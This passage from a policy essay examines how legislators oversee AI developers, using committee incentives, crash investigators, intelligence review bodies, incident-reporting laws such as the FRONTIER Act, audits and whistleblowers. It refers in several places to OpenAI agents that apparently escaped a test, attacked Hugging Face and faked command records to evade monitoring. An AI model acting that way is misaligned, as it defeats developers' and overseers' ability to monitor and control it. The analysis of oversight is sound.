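A company can also have allies in both parties. After the 2026 election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked the Democratic leaders to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing key committees. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, the groups wanted chairs who refuse money from the industry's political action committees. They evidently did not expect a change of party alone to keep the industry's allies out of those positions.

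A committee's jurisdiction matters too. In *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, which covers the same years as their earlier study, Parker and Dull find that "distributive" committees, which mainly hand out benefits, investigate less, and that committees overseeing agencies with broad legal discretion investigate more. A committee that sees AI mainly as a source of jobs and research money could therefore ask few questions, whichever party controls it.

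Josh Hawley investigated OpenAI while his own party held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Party rivalry can't explain that, so when a committee investigates a company, the chair's personal views may matter more than his party.

### Letting the minority ask

Some legislatures give the minority its own right to investigate, so that inquiry doesn't depend on who won the last election.

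Article 44 of Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members request one. The majority still holds most of the committee's seats, but a 2001 law lets a quarter of the committee's members insist on hearing evidence. The opposition may be too small to reach the threshold when it most needs these rights. After the 2013 election, the two opposition parties had only 127 of 631 seats, about 20 percent, so the Bundestag temporarily lowered the requirement for setting up a committee to 120 members.

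Three opposition parties in Germany used this right after the payments firm Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, having admitted that €1.9 billion was missing. They demanded an inquiry into how the authorities had missed the fraud. The parties had an electoral motive, because the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor in 2021. But the inquiry also produced facts that had little to do with the campaign. The head of the agency that supervises auditors admitted to the committee that he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was examining the company's auditor.

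In Britain, an opposition member chairs the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government spends and collects money. In 2012, under Margaret Hodge of the Labour Party, it questioned executives from Amazon, Google and Starbucks about how little tax they paid in Britain. An opposition chair can put a subject on the agenda but usually needs votes from members on the government's side to approve a report, which makes a purely partisan inquiry harder to run.

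The closest American equivalent is the statute that lets a few members of the oversight committees request records from an agency. House Democrats used it in 2017 to ask about the government's lease of a Washington building to President Trump's hotel business, and the agency refused. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the members could sue. They dropped the case in 2023 before the Supreme Court could decide it, and the Court then set the ruling aside, which left unsettled whether members can enforce the statute.

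### What the new majority has promised

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On election night, Senator Ed Markey wrote that "they are going to need to plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas.

Such promises are normal before a change of control. In 2010, when Barack Obama was president, Darrell Issa, the Republican about to chair the House oversight committee, said he wanted each of its seven subcommittees to hold one or two hearings a week.

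*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Eight of the ten latest entries on its 1 December list concern Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use to train their models. Of the other two, one concerns Google's dealings with schools and the other concerns Department of Homeland Security contractors. None concerns a developer's internal safety tests.

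This is roughly what research on divided government would predict, because the Nvidia case involves the president. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to get restricted chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Four senior House Democrats also asked Trump what he had known about the relationship and when.

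The list may only reflect the news that week. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But some of the new chairs have other priorities. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House science committee, talked mostly about the administration's cuts to research. She listed AI among her priorities for legislation, which is not the same as investigating developers.

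Democrats will have more freedom in the House. In the Senate, Republican ranking members could obstruct many subpoenas, although a senator such as Hawley, who already wants OpenAI's records, might consent to one.

### The interviews about Nvidia

On 1 December, before Democrats had taken over, the Republican leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang under oath, behind closed doors, for nearly 12 hours. They interviewed Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the next day.

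The Republicans running the inquiry disclosed information that was awkward for a Republican president. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, told reporters that the White House had asked Nvidia for its $25 million donation to Trump's ballroom. In November Mast had released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. On 4 December he and John Moolenaar, the China committee's chairman, published the full transcript of Huang's interview, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Outsiders can therefore check what members asked, which they can't do after most closed briefings.

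Senate Republicans were also critical. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility at a public hearing on 3 December and called for subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board.

The simple claim that a president's party won't investigate his friends is therefore wrong here. This may be because both parties worry about China, and because a spy scandal is the kind of shock that usually makes Congress pay attention. The timing may also have mattered, since Democrats were going to control the inquiry within weeks. Republicans could not have kept the facts hidden for long by declining to ask, and they would have had to explain their silence.

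House Republicans had planned to include the Intelligence Committee in the interviews but removed it shortly beforehand. A Republican spokesperson said in The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing* that this would "allow for the best use of the limited time" with the witnesses. According to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that classified material could come up in an unclassified session, and his side said the committee would hold its own classified session.

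Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that its members were "uniquely positioned" to ask how chips had reached China because they received regular intelligence briefings. Himes, Gregory Meeks of the Foreign Affairs Committee and a Democratic leadership source all said their party had no part in the decision (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*).

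Himes had a point about expertise. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) criticizes Huang for being unable to recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped the sales. Questioners who had read the intelligence might have reminded him or challenged him. Mast accused Huang, rather than Congress, of "willful blindness".

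Crawford's reasons are also plausible. Himes could easily have revealed something secret by how he phrased a question. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, separately argued that members should question the FBI before bringing in Huang. Hendrix and Jackson list Crawford among the Republicans who challenged Huang's reinstatement, so he was not simply defending the president's choice.

But AP's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reported on 2 December that nobody had scheduled the promised classified session, and a Democratic spokesperson said that Crawford had not formally requested one. Crawford's explanation would look sincere if he held the session before he lost the chair in January. A lack of interest would become more likely if he didn't, though a turf dispute between chairs could also explain the failure to hold it. Himes chose differently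 from his chairman and met Huang himself the morning after the interview.

### One AI committee or many?

The quarrel over the interviews was partly about which committee had jurisdiction, and the same problem affects AI as a whole. Several Democrats want to solve it with a new committee. On 9 September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee devoted to AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same two weeks later. Luján says that AI crosses too many committees' subjects and that the problem "is not a lack of congressional interest" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He thinks task forces and working groups have taught members something but can't provide sustained oversight.

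Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with members from both chambers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, it would supplement existing committees without taking over their power to write laws. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint select committee because of the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. The center, a liberal think tank, considers this threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

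The existing chairs have been less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse the proposal. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a House select committee to protect their jurisdictions.

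Neither chamber is certain to create a committee. Solender and Curi write that Jeffries "is creating" a House select committee, but Lau and colleagues say only that in October he declined to rule one out. Van Hollen lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he supported a committee.

A chair who guards her jurisdiction may want information but want to be the one who has it, like Richard Russell with the CIA. But leaving a subject to many committees can mean that nobody investigates, because each hopes that another will. In an example with invented numbers, a committee loses 3 points by running an inquiry, and every committee gains 10 if anyone runs one. A single responsible committee would always investigate. If seven committees share the subject and can't coordinate, then in the symmetric equilibrium each investigates only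 18 percent of the time, and there is a 25 percent chance that none of them does.

The example assumes that committees gain equally from anyone's inquiry. If the credit goes only to the committee that asks first, seven committees could produce too many inquiries. That may better describe the Nvidia case, where several committees competed to question the same man. It probably applies less to reading a developer's incident logs, which takes months and may not produce a headline.

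Relying on a single committee is also risky because oversight then depends entirely on its members. Feinstein recommended giving several committees authority over the same agency for this reason. In practice, though, committees may accomplish little. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps.

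### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has given one committee charge of a powerful new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could also write legislation, which joint committees normally can't do.

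The committee used these rights, so "willful ignorance" describes it poorly. It asked for more intelligence than the CIA's own overseers did, and in 1957 it held long public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, a subject the commission would have preferred to play down.

Even so, the committee promoted the industry it oversaw. Its members often complained that the commission was building reactors too slowly. In 1957 it produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Some of its leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, including New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington. This fits Parker and Dull's finding about distributive committees, since more nuclear spending meant more jobs in those states.

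Party rivalry did not correct this bias. From 1955 the committee had a Democratic majority under a Republican president, and its chairman, Clinton Anderson, fought bitterly with Lewis Strauss, who led the commission. But they fought largely over whether the government or private companies should build reactors, and both sides wanted more reactors. Rivalry makes a committee ask about subjects the parties disagree on, and neither party then had much to gain from asking whether the country was building reactors too fast.

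By the 1970s, critics objected that the same people were promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. Congress split the commission into separate agencies for research and regulation in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. An AI committee like Van Hollen's would pose less of this danger because other committees would keep their own power to legislate and investigate, but it would also have less power to act on what it learned.

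## Do independent investigators and duties to report make overseers inquire?

Independent investigators and duties to report usually get more information to overseers, but they do much less to make overseers want it. Legislators can go decades without acting on an investigator's advice. A duty to report can lead a curious legislator to ask fewer questions, because she may assume no report means no incident. Most of the new AI rules also send the reports to an executive office, which gives legislators a summary.

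### Crash investigators

In the 1970s Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, from the Department of Transportation, in roughly the way it split the Atomic Energy Commission. The NTSB had opened inside the department in 1967, alongside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. An investigator who blamed a crash on a bad design was therefore also blaming his own department for approving it.

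In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA could have ordered airlines to make those changes, but it let the manufacturer handle the repairs informally. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

At the end of that year, Congress passed a law making the board fully independent. Congress reasoned that investigators may have to criticize other agencies and can't do so properly while they belong to one.

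But the NTSB had criticized the door while the board was still part of the department, and the FAA made little use of the information. The 1974 law also dealt with this problem by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for refusing one.

The board can't make rules, so its record depends on persuading others. It has issued around 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of them. That is impressive, although the total includes many small changes and the board decides which responses are acceptable.

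Congress took decades to act on good advice about automatic braking for trains. The NTSB began recommending the system after a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and kept it on its list of most wanted improvements from 1990. Congress required it only in 2008, weeks after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The advice was public and members could reasonably object to the system's very high cost, so they were not willfully ignorant. But the Los Angeles collision did more to bring about the requirement than nearly four decades of independent reports.

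Independent investigators also need information from the companies they investigate. The NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to take part in its investigations because they know the equipment best. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had not supplied the names of the employees who might have worked on the panel. Boeing supplied them soon afterwards. The senators' interest helped the investigators get information, although the usual argument for having investigators is that they help legislators get it.

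The closest American equivalent to the NTSB for computer security lasted about three years. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The NTSB is harder to abolish because Congress established it by statute, though President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

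### Reviewers who can look for themselves

Unlike crash investigators, who know from the start that something went wrong, people who review an intelligence agency first have to find out whether anything did. This is easier if they can search the agency's files without asking for each one.

Staff of the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) have direct access to the computer systems of the country's civilian and military services. In the earlier example about access, a committee stayed polite because an agency could stop volunteering information. Direct access makes that threat much weaker, but reviewers still need to know what to look for, and they can't find what nobody recorded.

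The CTIVD publishes reports, which the responsible minister must send to parliament with a response. Parliament has sometimes requested a report itself. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the lower house asked the CTIVD to investigate how the Dutch services handled telecommunications data, and it reported the following year. The request was worth making because the CTIVD was a capable investigator, but parliament made it only after a scandal abroad. Secret findings go to a closed parliamentary committee, traditionally made up of party leaders, who have little time to study them.

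The CTIVD can also act when parliament doesn't. In 2022, after a complaint from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, it ordered the services to destroy five large collections of data. To people who care about the outcome, this power may matter more than whether legislators read the reports.

### An auditor needs someone to ask

Few investigators are better placed than GAO to get their findings to a legislature. GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. An agency that receives a GAO recommendation has to tell the relevant committees within 180 days what it has done in response.

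Yet GAO stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the CIA would not give it enough access. In 2001, GAO told a House panel that it had decided not to press for access, partly because Congress was not asking it to do work there. GAO had the skills and independence to investigate, but most of the time the committees that could have demanded access for it did not do so.

Congress returned to the subject in 2010 and told the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The resulting directive encourages cooperation but largely keeps GAO from reviewing core intelligence activities. An independent investigator established by law can therefore be of little use to overseers on the subject where they most need it.

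### What the notification laws changed

Congress can also require those it oversees to report to it. Before December 1974, no statute specifically required presidents to tell Congress about covert action. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment then barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found it important to national security and described it "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees. There were eventually eight of these committees.

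In 1975 the CIA told the committees, as the law required, about its secret aid to factions in Angola's civil war. Dick Clark, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on Africa, followed up by traveling to the region that August and came back opposed to the operation. In December, after press reports about it, the Senate voted to cut off the money. Other members had received the same notice and done nothing, so Clark's interest in Africa probably mattered as much as the law.

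The 1980 notification law went further than the earlier law by covering all intelligence activities, including significant ones that had not yet begun, though neither law gave the committees a veto. It also cut the number of committees notified from eight to two, which reduced the risk of leaks and let members specialize but made it less likely that a recipient would respond as Clark had.

Agencies could also meet the duty to report while telling members little. When the CIA's director briefed the Senate committee about Nicaragua in March 1984, he mentioned the mining of its harbors in a single sentence of a long session. Barry Goldwater, the chairman, missed it and later wrote the director a furious letter. The two sides then agreed on what the CIA would report in future. Less than two years later, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell the committees.

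### When a notice replaces a question

Even an honest reporting system can reduce inquiry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a serious incident in one month out of ten. A legislator can always find out by asking. Asking takes time and effort she values at 0.3, and learning about an incident is worth 10 to her. She gains 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 = 0.7 a month on average by asking, so she asks every month and learns of every incident.

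A new law then requires the agency to report incidents, and it reports four out of five. If a month passes without a report, the chance that the agency is hiding an incident is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent.

Asking would now bring her 0.22 on average, which is too little to justify it, so she stops. She is better off, because the reports she gets without asking are worth 0.8 a month to her, but she now misses a fifth of the incidents. The agency could also report less, because she would start asking again only if she believed it was hiding more than about 28 percent of incidents.

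The law has the opposite effect on a legislator who would not have asked anyway. If learning about an incident were worth only 2 to her, she would not find asking worthwhile even without the law, and she would learn nothing. With the law, she would learn about four incidents in five. A reporting duty therefore does the most good when the overseer is least curious, but only if the reports reach her, and the AI rules are weakest at ensuring that they do.

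### What AI developers must report

These rules differ in what counts as an incident and in who hears about it. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient | What the legislature gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | State emergency services office | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
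| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the financial services department | The office's yearly report |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 for the largest models | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | No routine incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | 72 hours | New Commerce Department official | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 |

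California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, they must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be the most valuable part of the law, because outsiders can't easily study those models.

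California officials must review developers' incident reports, but they don't have to reply or investigate. They may pass a report to the legislature but don't have to. A legislator who wants more than the yearly summary has to ask for it, and the office can refuse.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and the definition of that term on Counsel Stack includes models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the July attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the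 deception also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The command records that agents faked in July might have qualified if they showed such a risk.

New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, but it had not yet taken effect. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted an incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The governor and legislators later rewrote much of the act to resemble California's law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as closely related state laws on frontier safety that a federal law could displace.

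In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, replaces the requirement to report "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

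Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require further documents and information from these providers, and to fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. A member of Congress who writes to OpenAI has no comparable power. But the Commission is the EU's executive, and members of the European Parliament who want to know what it learned have to ask it.

### The FRONTIER Act

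The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the first general federal duty for AI developers to report incidents. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party.

The bill puts an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. Any company that has trained a model above California's computing threshold would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the July attack probably would have qualified.

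The deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. The bill could have helped more in May, when the agents first reached the internet. But its definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means, so the company would have been the first to decide whether there was anything to report.

The report would only have to give the date, say why the event qualifies, and state whether the model was in internal use, unless later regulations required more. Large developers would also send a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The Under Secretary "shall review" every report a developer submits, so someone would have to read it, but she would not have to answer it or tell Congress about it individually.

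*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, on OpenAI's escaped agents: "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Yet the bill makes the reports confidential. Congress would get "anonymized and aggregated" information once a year, without trade secrets or details of developers' safeguards. A committee could learn, for example, that six incidents had occurred, but not which companies had them. A member who wanted to know more would have to ask the same companies and officials as before.

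Congress would hear more in an emergency. According to Trahan's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive each suspension order.

The bill also repeats part of the arrangement that Congress ended for transport in 1974. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license the organizations that check the largest companies. If one of those companies had an accident, she would review a failure that her own rules and licensees had not prevented. She would have no subpoena power to investigate it, though she could order an extra assessment of a very large developer.

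It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without him. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build better ones. She released an outline on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that she had not released the bill text.

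As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though state attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports. Trahan's outline would instead let more protective state laws survive, so an incident that one office ignored might still reach another.

### Rules that miss the incident

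A reporting duty can fail to cover the event that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with a Republican, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

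Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, avoids part of this problem by covering dangerous capabilities as well as harm. These capabilities include speeding up the improvement of AI systems in ways that the developer believes could threaten national security or public safety. A developer could have something to report before an accident, though this would depend heavily on what it believed.

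Better drafting alone may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control and several other risks it covers. The framework would leave a federal center to develop the methods later, together with the firms it would be measuring. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, the government still hadn't settled which incidents had to be reported. While such questions remain open, an overseer may ask less because she thinks she already has a reporting system.

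### Who checks the auditors?

Audits reduce the danger that a developer reports only what it wants to. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether those plans were good enough. That organization would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.

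These rules are stronger than the terms under which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI. The verifier could request any records it reasonably needed and would have to describe any material limit on its access. The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to consider an emergency order but could decline to issue one.

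The yearly auditors would have less freedom. A company could make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions resemble those on Gang of Eight briefings, though an auditor has colleagues and technical training to help her interpret what she sees.

In both cases the company would choose and pay its auditor. The legislation bars large developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. To address this, the bill provides for a yearly GAO report to one House committee and one Senate committee on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry and what threatens that independence. This is one of the few provisions that would send information directly to legislators from a source Congress controls.

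Having GAO review the licensed verifiers is a good idea, but it leaves two gaps. The review would not cover the yearly auditors, and GAO's reports would describe the market for verification, so they might not reveal much about any developer's models. The extra work would also go to an office that has been losing staff.

The auditing and data-sharing requirements in the earlier draft drew criticism from the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft already protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains. The FRONTIER Act keeps a version of this protection, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The protection may encourage firms to enter a risky business, but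 it also removes one of the usual penalties for a careless audit.

### Testers who need an invitation

Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, opened in 2023 as part of the government's science and technology department, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. It has skilled staff and does not seek audit contracts. But it has no legal right to a model, so the developer decides what to share and when. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the institute access before release, despite promises at a summit the previous November. Access later improved, and that autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release.

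American testing is voluntary too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

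Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill with a Republican colleague on 10 November that would make the reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

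That last provision protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that if officials neglect their duty, the company isn't harmed and the public will find it hard to notice. The bill would give the NSA a chance to look but wouldn't ensure that it looked carefully. Legislators would also have to rely on the NSA to tell them what it found, and the agency has often told them little.

Developers have promised a private version of the same access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work there for months could see far more than METR and Redwood saw in six days. They might notice a warning while staff were still arguing about it, before anyone had decided whether to include it in a report.

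But a company that grants access by choice can narrow or end it. Evaluators who need the company's permission to stay may ask their hardest questions only about matters they consider urgent. Legislators would depend less on the company's goodwill if a law protected the evaluators' access and let them report directly to a committee. Without such a law, a member could at least ask both companies to say publicly if they withdraw an evaluator's access.

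### Employees who report

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, as the warnings missing from OpenAI's August reply suggest. They risk more than an auditor does, because they can lose their jobs.

European law gives whistleblowers the clearest right to an answer. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It forbids retaliation and normally requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

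California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The law gives less protection to an engineer outside this group, even if he notices the problem himself.

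Congress has moved more slowly. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the committee had not considered amendments or voted on it by late November 2026. At the state level, a Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

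The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act contained whistleblower protections, but the bill left them out. It lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an engineer could tell the Under Secretary about something his employer had omitted from its own report. The bill would require the Under Secretary to read the employer's report, but says only that she "may" read the engineer's.

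## Can not knowing be made costly for the overseer?

The law can penalize some people for not knowing. Courts can convict a drug courier who deliberately avoids looking in the suitcase, and shareholders can sue directors who never set up a way to hear about safety problems. Nobody can sue a legislator for failing to ask a question, so any penalty has to come from voters, colleagues or a later inquiry. They can penalize the legislator fairly only if they can tell that she turned information down.

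### Willful blindness in court

The US Supreme Court set out the usual legal test for willful ignorance in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that its fryer was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the design.

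To win, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging other companies to infringe a patent. The Court accepted willful blindness in place of knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The vote was 8–1, with Anthony Kennedy dissenting, according to the copy of the ruling on FindLaw. The majority found Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer especially revealing.

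The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Someone who merely knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and carries on is reckless, not willfully blind, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is only negligent.

This test would excuse many overseers. John Stennis took a deliberate action when he reportedly interrupted James Schlesinger, but nothing shows that he thought the operation was probably illegal. A legislator who strongly suspects an abuse and never raises the subject might also be excused, because the Court required active efforts to avoid knowing. Sarch's wider definition in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) would include her, because it requires only serious suspicions and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to check them.

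### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Courts have traditionally reasoned that people who deliberately avoid the truth are just as culpable as people who know it. There is also a practical reason to punish willful ignorance. In one of Sarch's examples, a car company's chief executive suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them not to bother and never to mention it again. If ignorance always protected him, he could profit from the fraud without risking punishment. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) adds that knowledge is hard to prove and that white-collar defendants are thought especially likely to exploit this through plausible deniability, as legislators also could.

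Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether avoiding knowledge is always as bad as having it. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes criminal defense lawyers who rarely ask clients whether they committed the crime and who cut off clients who seem too eager to talk. Luban takes a counterfactual approach to blame, which considers what the person would have done if he had known. Someone who would have gone ahead anyway resembles someone who knew, and seems more culpable than someone who would have stopped.

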